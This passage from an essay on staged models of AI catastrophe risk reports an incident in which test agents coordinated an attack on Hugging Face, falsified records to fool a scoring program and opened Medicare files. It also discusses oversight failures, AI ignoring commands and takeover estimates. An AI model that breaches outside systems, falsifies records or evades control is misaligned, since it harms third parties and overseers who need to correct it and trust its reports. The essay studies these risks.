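| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests. |
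| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack. |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR studies what AI systems can do and how they behave. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

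Late intervention did work here, and it came from Hugging Face, the company under attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had "caught and contained" the attack without knowing who was responsible. But the agents' activity had already dropped by then. Many of their test runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why, so Hugging Face's defences may only partly explain why the attack stopped.

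OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Staff investigated the 27 June alert, two weeks before the attack, and learned that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of those messages in early July. The company had much of the information it needed, but the people who could have stopped the tests for good either didn't have it or didn't understand it.

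OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but the agents were back online three days later. Gruetzemacher warns that this will happen when people relax containment before removing the threat. OpenAI had repaired the service the agents exploited, but it kept testing a model that had learned during training to look for such openings. Removing the model took time even after OpenAI understood the problem. It had reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running. It shut that version down on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the attack, even though it controlled every copy and was looking for them.

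### How much the delays tell us

OpenAI took about eight days from the start of the attack to notice anything wrong, and another day to make the connection. A response after eight days is late but still useful against data theft, whereas a harm that doubles every day would have grown 256-fold by then. Whether such a delay is tolerable or fatal could therefore depend on how quickly the harm spreads after the trigger.

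This delay occurred without anyone having to outwit OpenAI. METR found that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. But wherever the agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were trying to fool the program that scored their test, not a human investigator. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A system that was hiding from people would probably be harder to find, so we can infer little from this case about how long it would take to find one.

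Better monitoring might also have shortened the delay. OpenAI says its current system, which reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitoring with hindsight, and METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. An earlier alert helps only if people act on it. On 19 July, the agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

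OpenAI's products have more safeguards than these tests did. Adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems in the same test more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about the products, but a company usually tests a new model internally before releasing it, so the least restricted systems may also be the newest and most capable.

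Gruetzemacher suggests that extreme incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones, so a catastrophe could be easier to notice than a data breach. A country would certainly notice if its power failed, but it might not know the cause. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack, it still did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it could not ask the right company to shut them down.

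Another incident took longer to come to light. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. By then there was nothing left to interrupt, so officials could only deal with the consequences.

We can't estimate how long detection usually takes from two incidents. METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. But even a complete list of known incidents would leave out those nobody has noticed yet, which have the longest delays. The typical delay among known incidents is therefore probably shorter than the typical delay among all incidents.

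### Sorting the causes afterwards

The main causes of the attack on Hugging Face fit the three stages reasonably well.

| Stage | Causes of the attack |
|---|---|
| Background | Training that sometimes rewarded cheating; internal tests with weaker safeguards than products; unclear rules about who should stop a test |
| Intermediate | A very persistent model that had learned to probe its surroundings; tasks that may have had no solution; a way for agents to exchange messages; the decision to resume testing on 7 July |
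| Trigger | The first successful intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July |

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents kept trying to solve them, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to break the rules.

As in 1914, the trigger depends on which event we count as the harm. If the harm is agents using the internet without permission, the trigger came in May, and the events of July were consequences.

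Investigators who have the records still emphasise different causes. OpenAI describes the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had the answers but believed the program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

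OpenAI does not list competition between developers among the causes. Competition may not have mattered here, but a company investigating itself is more likely to find causes it can fix alone. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what motives led to the behaviour in the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to run these investigations or at least review the results.

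The table is much easier to fill in now than it would have been at the end of June. OpenAI's staff knew by then that agents were exchanging messages, but the attack had not happened yet, so they could not have known that the messages were an intermediate cause of it. The messages might have led to nothing worse than an overloaded server.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They stand out partly because we know what followed. Suppose a company receives 1,000 equally worrying alerts a year and only one comes before a serious attack. If staff stopped a test for every alert, they would stop almost three a day, nearly all of them harmless. With its 30-minute rule, OpenAI accepts some unnecessary stops so that staff can stop a test before they know what it might cause.

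## Does dividing a scenario into stages distort its probability?

Dividing a scenario into stages often distorts its probability, usually by making a catastrophe look too unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is sound, but people distort the result when they use the wrong probabilities or leave out other routes to catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. His argument concerns "APS systems" (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They plan using a model of the world and understand what they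 could gain from having power over people.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
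| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises run roughly from background to intermediate to triggering causes, though he doesn't sort them into these categories. The incentives in the second premise are a background cause, the deployment of unsafe systems is an intermediate cause, and the first harmful bid for power is the trigger.

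The third premise lowers the overall probability as much as any other. Carlsmith thought that training systems not to seek power might work well, at least where people can observe the behaviour, and that the threat of lawsuits and regulation would make companies wary of deploying a system they had doubts about. But a system might hide its aims, or a company under pressure might deploy it despite the doubts.

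In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Modest increases in the individual probabilities are enough to double the total. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives a product of 10%. His low and high estimates ran from 0.1% to 40%, so the original 5% was not a precise figure.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the crowded early months of the campaign to the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%.

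Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this forecast to illustrate what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Anyone who lists enough stages and gives each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. Trump's victory doesn't prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Silver's reasoning combined three errors and would have been poor even if Trump had lost.

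One error is to use *unconditional* probabilities, when each figure should be the chance that Trump passes a stage given that he has passed all the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won the first primaries is probably more popular than the experts thought, so his chance at the next stage should be well above 50%. Even people who know this rule find it hard to apply, because imagining a surprise rarely changes our minds as much as seeing it happen.

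People also avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose an event really has a 90% chance, and someone divides it into 24 steps. Each step then needs a probability of about 99.6%, which most people would feel overconfident giving to anything about the future. If they gave each step 95% instead, the event would seem to have only a 29% chance.

Finally, some stages on the list may be optional. A fight at the convention would have mattered only if no candidate had a majority of delegates by then, and Trump had one. Similarly, suppose there is a 40% chance that a company builds a dangerous model, a 50% chance that it then releases the model, and a 10% chance that someone then uses it to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 2% risk of catastrophe. But if there is a 20% chance that someone steals the model when it isn't released, the necessary stage is outsiders getting the model, not the company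 releasing it. That stage has a 60% chance, which raises the risk to 2.4%.

### How much correlation can matter

Suppose we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds. In the dangerous world, companies are reckless, AI is hard to control, and each of five stages leading to catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. In the safe world, each stage has a 10% chance. Within each world, the stages are independent.

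Averaged over the two worlds, every stage has a 50% chance. Someone who multiplies the averages gets:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

But the true probability of all five stages is:

(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.30

The naive answer is too low by a factor of almost ten, even though each average is correct. The mistake is to ignore what we learn about the world from each stage. Once the first stage has happened, the chance that we live in the dangerous world rises from 50% to 90%, which makes the later stages much more likely.

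| Stage | Average probability | Probability given all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |

Multiplying the last column gives the correct 30%.

Correlation can also make the naive answer too high. Suppose a takeover requires two stages, a serious incident and then a failure to stop the system, and each has a 50% chance on average. If the incident frightens governments into preparing, the chance of failing to stop the system afterwards might be only 20%. The risk is then 10%, not 25%. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, which would certainly get people's attention. That could make the fifth premise less likely after the fourth, if people could still do anything by then.

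Reviews of Carlsmith's work offer a little evidence that people's judgements about the stages are correlated. Many of the reviewers gave their own probabilities for the six premises, and an analysis posted online found that these were positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. Someone who gave a high probability to one premise usually gave high probabilities to the others. If the 15 correlations were independent and each was as likely to be negative as positive, the chance of two or fewer being negative would be only 0.4%.

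But the 15 correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same few reviewers. One reviewer who gives high figures throughout can make most of them positive. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave high figures throughout, and the analyst had to fill in some of his separate figures because he had grouped several premises together. The analyst also left out one reviewer, and admitted that the result might not have appeared in the post if it had been the opposite.

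Even a solid result would describe only the reviewers. A reviewer can be pessimistic about all six premises and still condition each one properly on the others. The pattern is a good reason not to average the reviewers' figures for each premise and then multiply the averages, because that would repeat the mistake in the two-worlds example. It is weak evidence that any particular reviewer's total is too low.

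### What Soares disagrees with

Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he calls that number "much too low". He objects partly because Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring many things to happen together, when it may be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong.

Most of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates, however, comes from their views of the premises. Soares gave the second and third premises a combined probability of 95%, and the last three a combined probability of 95% as well. With Carlsmith's own 65% for the first premise, the product would be about 59%. The six-premise format allows a high estimate if someone believes the premises, so correcting the method would not settle the disagreement.

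The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks the argument is framed around avoiding a catastrophe, when the real goal is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this framing may bias everyone's estimates downwards. This is a fair point about what a low estimate means, because if APS systems first became possible in 2071, the first premise would be false but the danger would still be ahead.

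### In defence of multiplying

The rule for multiplying stages, which mathematicians call the chain rule, is true of any events, however strongly they are correlated:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

So the "fallacy" is a set of mistakes in applying a valid rule. Someone who refuses to divide a scenario into stages can make the opposite mistake. Carlsmith warns that a forecast with few premises, or none, can hide how many things would have to happen. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of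 them alone. Details can make a story feel plausible, and estimating the probability of each step is a good way to resist that effect.

Carlsmith discusses all three errors and tries to reduce their effect. In an appendix, he recasts the argument with only three premises, and he also asks how likely things are to go well instead of badly. The three-premise version again gives about 5%. This shows that the number of premises alone didn't produce the low figure, but it isn't an independent check, because he had already settled on his view and says he tried to keep his answers consistent. Giving the long version to one group of people and the short version to another would be more informative.

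He also accepts that some of the stages are optional, so the product is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. Researchers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or a system might begin to affect the world before anyone chooses to deploy it. The second possibility seems more plausible after the attack on Hugging Face. In an online discussion, he doubted that such routes make up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up only half, the total would be 10% instead of 5%.

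### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years, and they find four main ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
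- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They see a serious difficulty with each. AI has improved quickly and may well continue to. A ban requires rival countries to agree. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight has to keep working for thousands of years, and even small risks add up over that time.

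Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To calculate the risk, we take the chance that the first fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of success after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues compare several outlooks:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
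|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The strong optimist's probability for each way of surviving is nine times the pessimist's, but their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Even so, Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will save us. To keep the risk below 5%, they must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed if the plateaus failed. Someone who finds every story of destruction speculative may not have noticed how confident in survival they must be to put the risk below 5%.

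*AI Survival Stories* uses arithmetic similar to Carlsmith's. Denying any of Carlsmith's premises gives a survival story, and both methods multiply the probabilities of several conditions for disaster, so both can go wrong when those conditions are correlated. They differ mainly in how omissions affect the result. Overlooking a route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's estimate of the risk too low, while overlooking a way to survive makes the estimate in *AI Survival Stories* too high.

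### Replies to the survival stories

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but doubts the 50% chance it gives oversight. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the 50% depends on aligned AI, that half is lost once alignment has failed. Oversight then has a 25% chance of succeeding, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) If a third of the 50% depends on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%.

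These figures depend on how one groups the methods of oversight, so they aren't better estimates than 6.25%. But they show how easily someone can write down a conditional probability without thinking through the condition. Cappelen and colleagues say the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap.

Grossi also points out that pursuing one route to survival can make another less likely to work. Suppose an accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and research loses its funding. If powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, the people who have to oversee it will understand it less well than if nobody had attempted a ban. The chance that oversight works therefore depends on how the ban failed, not just on whether it did.

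In another reply, Dung describes a survival story that doesn't fit well into the four. Many powerful AI systems might exist, all beyond human control and many misaligned, but each might be unable to destroy humanity because the others would stop it. Adding a category for "other survival stories" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Grossi shows how much the risk estimate depends on the number of stories in that category. One extra story with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, while four such stories would cut it to 0.4%.

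Dung would use arguments for destruction to find a lower bound on the risk and survival stories to find an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. This test is useful, but the results are bounds only if the probabilities behind them are right. For example, Carlsmith's 5% is not a minimum for someone who gives his third premise a 10% chance.

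Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. We list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and we rarely miss the one that matters. The comparison isn't convincing, because we know the usual reasons from having been to many parties, and nobody has experience of surviving superintelligent AI.

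One success may also not be enough. Vredenburgh argues that AI could still endanger humanity after a technical plateau if institutions came to depend on many weak, connected systems, as banks did before the financial crisis. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because AI that can cause extinction over hundreds of years is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Their definition saves the formula but makes a plateau harder to reach, so anyone who took a plateau to mean only that AI stops short of superintelligence should assign it a lower probability.

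### What a staged estimate has to state

A staged estimate needs a definite outcome and a date. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but Carlsmith's figure covers power-seeking systems until 2070, while the optimist's covers destruction by AI over thousands of years. The two estimates also use different definitions of the outcome, since Cappelen and colleagues would not count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people considerable freedom in their own lives. The two figures therefore couldn't serve as the ends of Dung's range.

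Each stage's probability should be given with the condition it assumes and a short account of what we would have learned by then. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the person estimating the fifth stage imagined a world where the first four had already happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for risk models that capture how components and pathways depend on one another. According to Jackson and colleagues, most work on catastrophic AI risk leaves its uncertainty implicit, in a narrative or a set of scenarios, although experts dispute both the stages and the numbers. Giving a range for each stage and listing the routes left out would make these disputes easier to see.

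The estimate should also specify what it assumes people will do to prevent the catastrophe. A 5% risk could mean that the problem is easy, or that it is hard and people will work on it intensively. The two interpretations call for opposite funding decisions. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy more than the overall probability.

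*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that even careful estimates are unreliable, because human extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for us to predict its odds from past cases. On this view, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. This is a strong objection to basing a law on the total probability, especially when one careful author's range runs from 0.1% to 40%. It matters less to someone who uses the stages to find where two people disagree or to compare interventions.

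Some of these errors matter less than others when we compare interventions. If we underestimate the total probability by ignoring correlation or avoiding extreme probabilities, we will probably spend too little, but we may still choose the right stage. Mistaking an optional stage for a necessary one can lead us to fund the wrong stage. In the earlier example of a dangerous model, someone who forgot about theft would expect a ban on release to remove all the risk. The ban would actually leave a third of it, and better security might be the cheaper way to deal with the rest.

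## Do AI catastrophes really unfold in stages?

Only some AI catastrophes would unfold in stages. An attack with an engineered pathogen has a clear beginning, and the steps before it come in a fairly fixed order. A slow loss of human influence over the economy might have no clear beginning and no fixed order of steps. Critics also object to dividing causes into stages because accidents often come from interactions between parts that are all working, and because a process that people block may continue by another route. They add that calling a cause distant may make it seem unimportant.

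### Catastrophes without a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

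Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable. People no longer trust any source of information, and they riot. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

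This story does have a trigger, the cyberattack, and the story fits the three stages quite well. The main difference under the accumulative hypothesis is that the trigger matters less. A sturdier society would have survived the same attack, and one this fragile would probably have collapsed after some other shock if the attack had failed.

It is less clear that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but the world economy was growing again the following year, so the case for permanent damage gets little support from it.

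In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors worry that people will lose influence little by little as society comes to depend on AI, a process that is harder to fit into a staged account. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, draws on their work to describe how this could happen. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more and more tasks. Companies and governments that don't hand those tasks over lose out to rivals that do, so AI systems end up making most of the decisions that shape society.

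Many of these systems would serve one group at the expense of others, or pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, instead of human wellbeing. People might then struggle to take back control, because the richest might be benefiting from these systems, anyone who stopped using AI while others continued would fall behind, and few people might still have the skills to do the work. Each step could be a sensible decision by the person who took it, and no single event would start the harm.

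One reply is that a process without a trigger can still have a point of no return. Suppose a country's tax office hands 5% of its work to AI each year and lets go of the staff who did it. The office could return to human staff as long as people still do at least 30% of the work, because they could train replacements. It loses that option in the fifteenth year. Taxpayers notice nothing unusual that year, so nobody would use an emergency shutdown plan. But a rule that people must do at least 30% of the work would prevent the loss, and it would be most urgent in the years just before that.

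Real thresholds are much harder to find. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to recognise the early signs that a society is approaching one. A point of no return also depends on what people are willing to endure. The tax office could rebuild its staff after the fifteenth year if the country put up with several years of chaos. We can still divide a gradual catastrophe into stages, but people may not realise they have entered the last one until it is too late.

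### When every part works as intended

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples tells its maintenance agent to delete any medication record that nobody has opened for a year. Later, a new privacy rule allows nurses to open a record only when a prescription changes. The nurses comply, and the agent, as instructed, deletes the records of patients on stable, long-term prescriptions. The hospital's fault tree doesn't contain this accident, because every branch starts with a mistake or an attack.

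The computer scientist Nancy Leveson rejects models based on chains of events mainly because of accidents like this. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while it stays within certain limits, and an accident happens when the people and machines responsible for keeping it there fail, even if no part has broken.

Steve Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply Leveson's approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They report her view that control often weakens gradually. Staff become complacent after years without an accident, or don't update their understanding of the system when it changes. Eventually some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Leveson thinks investigators should ask how the organisation let its control weaken, rather than concentrate on preventing that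 event from happening again.

This account also has lasting conditions and a trigger, so Leveson's quarrel is partly with what people do with a chain of events once they have drawn it. Her method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards (states of the system that could lead to them).
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives commands, what carries them out and what information comes back.
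3. Look for ways in which each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and why a safe command might have no effect.

Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspected terrorists' messages and alert an officer when it detects a bomb plot. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Human controllers check samples of the conversations, including some that the agent did not flag. They can update the agent, change the terms it looks for or take it out of service. The table shows how their commands could be unsafe.

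| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The controllers leave an agent that misses plots in service. |
| It is unnecessary and does harm | They update an agent that was working well, and it starts to make errors. |
| It comes at the wrong time | They take a faulty agent out of service too late. |
| It lasts for the wrong time | They take the agent out of service, wrongly decide that it is safe and put it back. |

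The last row resembles what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when staff cut off the agents' access after an outage but resumed testing two days later.

The researchers also list more general causes of a loss of control, many of which are not faults in the AI. Regulators may not have written the necessary rules, or may relax existing ones after a lucky period without accidents. An organisation may depend on the AI too much to switch it off. The people in charge may overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do, or believe it shares their goals because it behaved well in tests.

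Other causes lie in the AI itself. It may ignore commands that conflict with its goals, or reject a genuine command by claiming that the sender is an imposter. It may also disobey because it correctly predicts that the command would cause an accident. People might be grateful for that, but it would still be a loss of control.

Barrett and colleagues found the framework "straightforward to apply", which is weak evidence because they designed it. They did not compare it with other methods, but they cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Their own list covers only the simple case in which people oversee a system that contains AI and is already in use. It leaves out both groups of interacting agents and systems that nobody in particular controls, so it does not yet cover the attack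 on Hugging Face or gradual disempowerment.

Staged diagrams can include feedback. If incidents at the hospital lead more IT staff to resign, an analyst can draw each month separately, so that a shortage in January causes incidents that month, which worsen the shortage in February. But covering a year this way takes 24 boxes, compared with two for a diagram without the loop. The labels also become less useful, because the shortage is now both a cause and a result of the incidents.

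A simple diagram may still be good enough if the loop is slow. If resignations take a year to affect the hospital and the question is whether to install an update next week, leaving resignations out of the diagram does little harm.

### Processes that survive the loss of a part

A hacker who meets a safeguard may look for a way around it, but adaptation can also happen without anyone intending it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

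Critch tells several versions of a story about competition between companies. In the first, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too quickly for governments to follow. They supply people with cheap goods for years, but eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

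Humanity dies out in every version. In the second, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand more detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose importance.

Someone who diagrammed only the first version in stages might conclude that banning the management software would prevent the catastrophe. The second version suggests that the ban would only change the order in which people lost their jobs. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure to compete as well as make individual AI systems safer. Changing the whole process may be easier than changing one participant, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group to skip the restaurant than one member to leave the others.

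The stories explain the idea well, but they can't show that real competition is so hard to divert, because Critch chose how they end. It sometimes matters a great deal whether a person or a machine carries out a step. In another of Critch's stories, a false alarm starts a war between two countries that have threatened each other with total retaliation, whether machines retaliate automatically or people do so on orders. But in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of incoming American missiles, judged that it was false and reported a malfunction, whereas a machine built to pass on every warning would have reported an attack.

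Critch's argument is compatible with stages, since a staged account can include competition as a background cause. But it means we can't treat the list of routes to catastrophe as fixed. Before claiming that a measure would prevent a catastrophe, we should ask what companies would do next if it worked. If they would reach the same result another way five years later, the measure would only delay the catastrophe by five years, though that may still be worth a lot.

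Robust processes can also be useful. Critch supports a proposal for organisations to compete to find better ways of regulating AI, so that regulation could keep pace with the technology no matter which organisation succeeded.

### Does "distant" come to mean "unimportant"?

Krieger objected to the words "proximal" and "distal" in public health partly because they lead people to confuse a cause's distance with its strength. Someone who hears that poverty is a distal cause of lung cancer and smoking a proximal one may conclude that poverty matters less.

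In AI, too, calling a cause distant could lead people to overlook it. Barrett and Baum's fault tree has no separate place for competition between developers, and OpenAI did not list competition among the causes of the Hugging Face attack, but we can't tell whether the idea of distance influenced either omission. Writers on AI also call competition a "root" cause, which can mislead people in the opposite direction by making it sound more important than the causes that follow it.

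A cause that acts through a single chain of events has a weaker effect the more steps separate it from the catastrophe. Suppose strong competition doubles the chance that a developer skips a safety test, from 20% to 40%, and skipping the test doubles the chance that the developer releases a dangerous model, from 5% to 10%. Competition then raises the overall chance of a dangerous release only from 6% to 7%, because there is a 5% chance of one even when the developer runs the test.

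But competition affects many developers and many decisions besides this one. The small effects add up, as in the earlier example of better relations between governments. We can't tell how strong a cause is from its place in the sequence, so an analyst who calls a cause "distant" should estimate how much the risk would fall without it.

Krieger's criticism may matter more for AI than for public health. If a word leads epidemiologists to underrate poverty as a cause of illness, they can correct the mistake by comparing rates of illness among millions of rich and poor people. Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to compare, so a mistake caused by a misleading word could go uncorrected for much longer.

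### Starting from vulnerability

Staged accounts usually begin with something dangerous, such as a misaligned system, and follow it towards the harm. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think researchers pay too much attention to spectacular dangers and too little to the weaknesses that would let a smaller one destroy us. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

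existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The *hazard* is the outside source of danger. *Vulnerability* is a weakness in human society that makes us more likely to succumb to it, and *exposure* is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake is a hazard, a badly built house is vulnerable to it, and the house is exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. The formula implies that reducing any one of the three reduces the risk, although it can't be used to calculate the risk because the three quantities have no agreed units.

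Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as our need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids, or because people acted carelessly, such as security flaws in computer chips used all over the world. A few are deliberate, such as when an intelligence service finds a flaw in the software that runs power grids and keeps it secret so that it can attack a rival later.

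In a staged account, most of these weaknesses would be background or intermediate causes, and the hazard would often be the trigger. Liu and colleagues accept that even a very fragile society needs some event to set off a collapse, though the event may be too small for anyone to notice. Their approach differs from a staged account in starting from the weaknesses, so the analyst doesn't have to predict which event will come.

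Suppose 50 different shocks each have an independent 0.5% chance of bringing down a power grid in a given year. The chance of at least one collapse is about 22%. If an analyst has thought of 20 of the shocks, preventing all 20 would lower the chance to 14%. Strengthening the grid so that every shock is half as likely to bring it down would lower the chance to 12%, without anyone needing to identify the other 30.

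This approach does little against a hazard that no society could withstand, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. Liu and colleagues say that prevention is the only way to deal with such hazards. A hostile superintelligence might be another example, if it were as powerful as the decisive hypothesis assumes.

They also warn that a remedy can create new weaknesses. AI surveillance could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but also help a dictator find opponents. They concede that considering vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards makes a response harder to design.

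### When harms make one another worse

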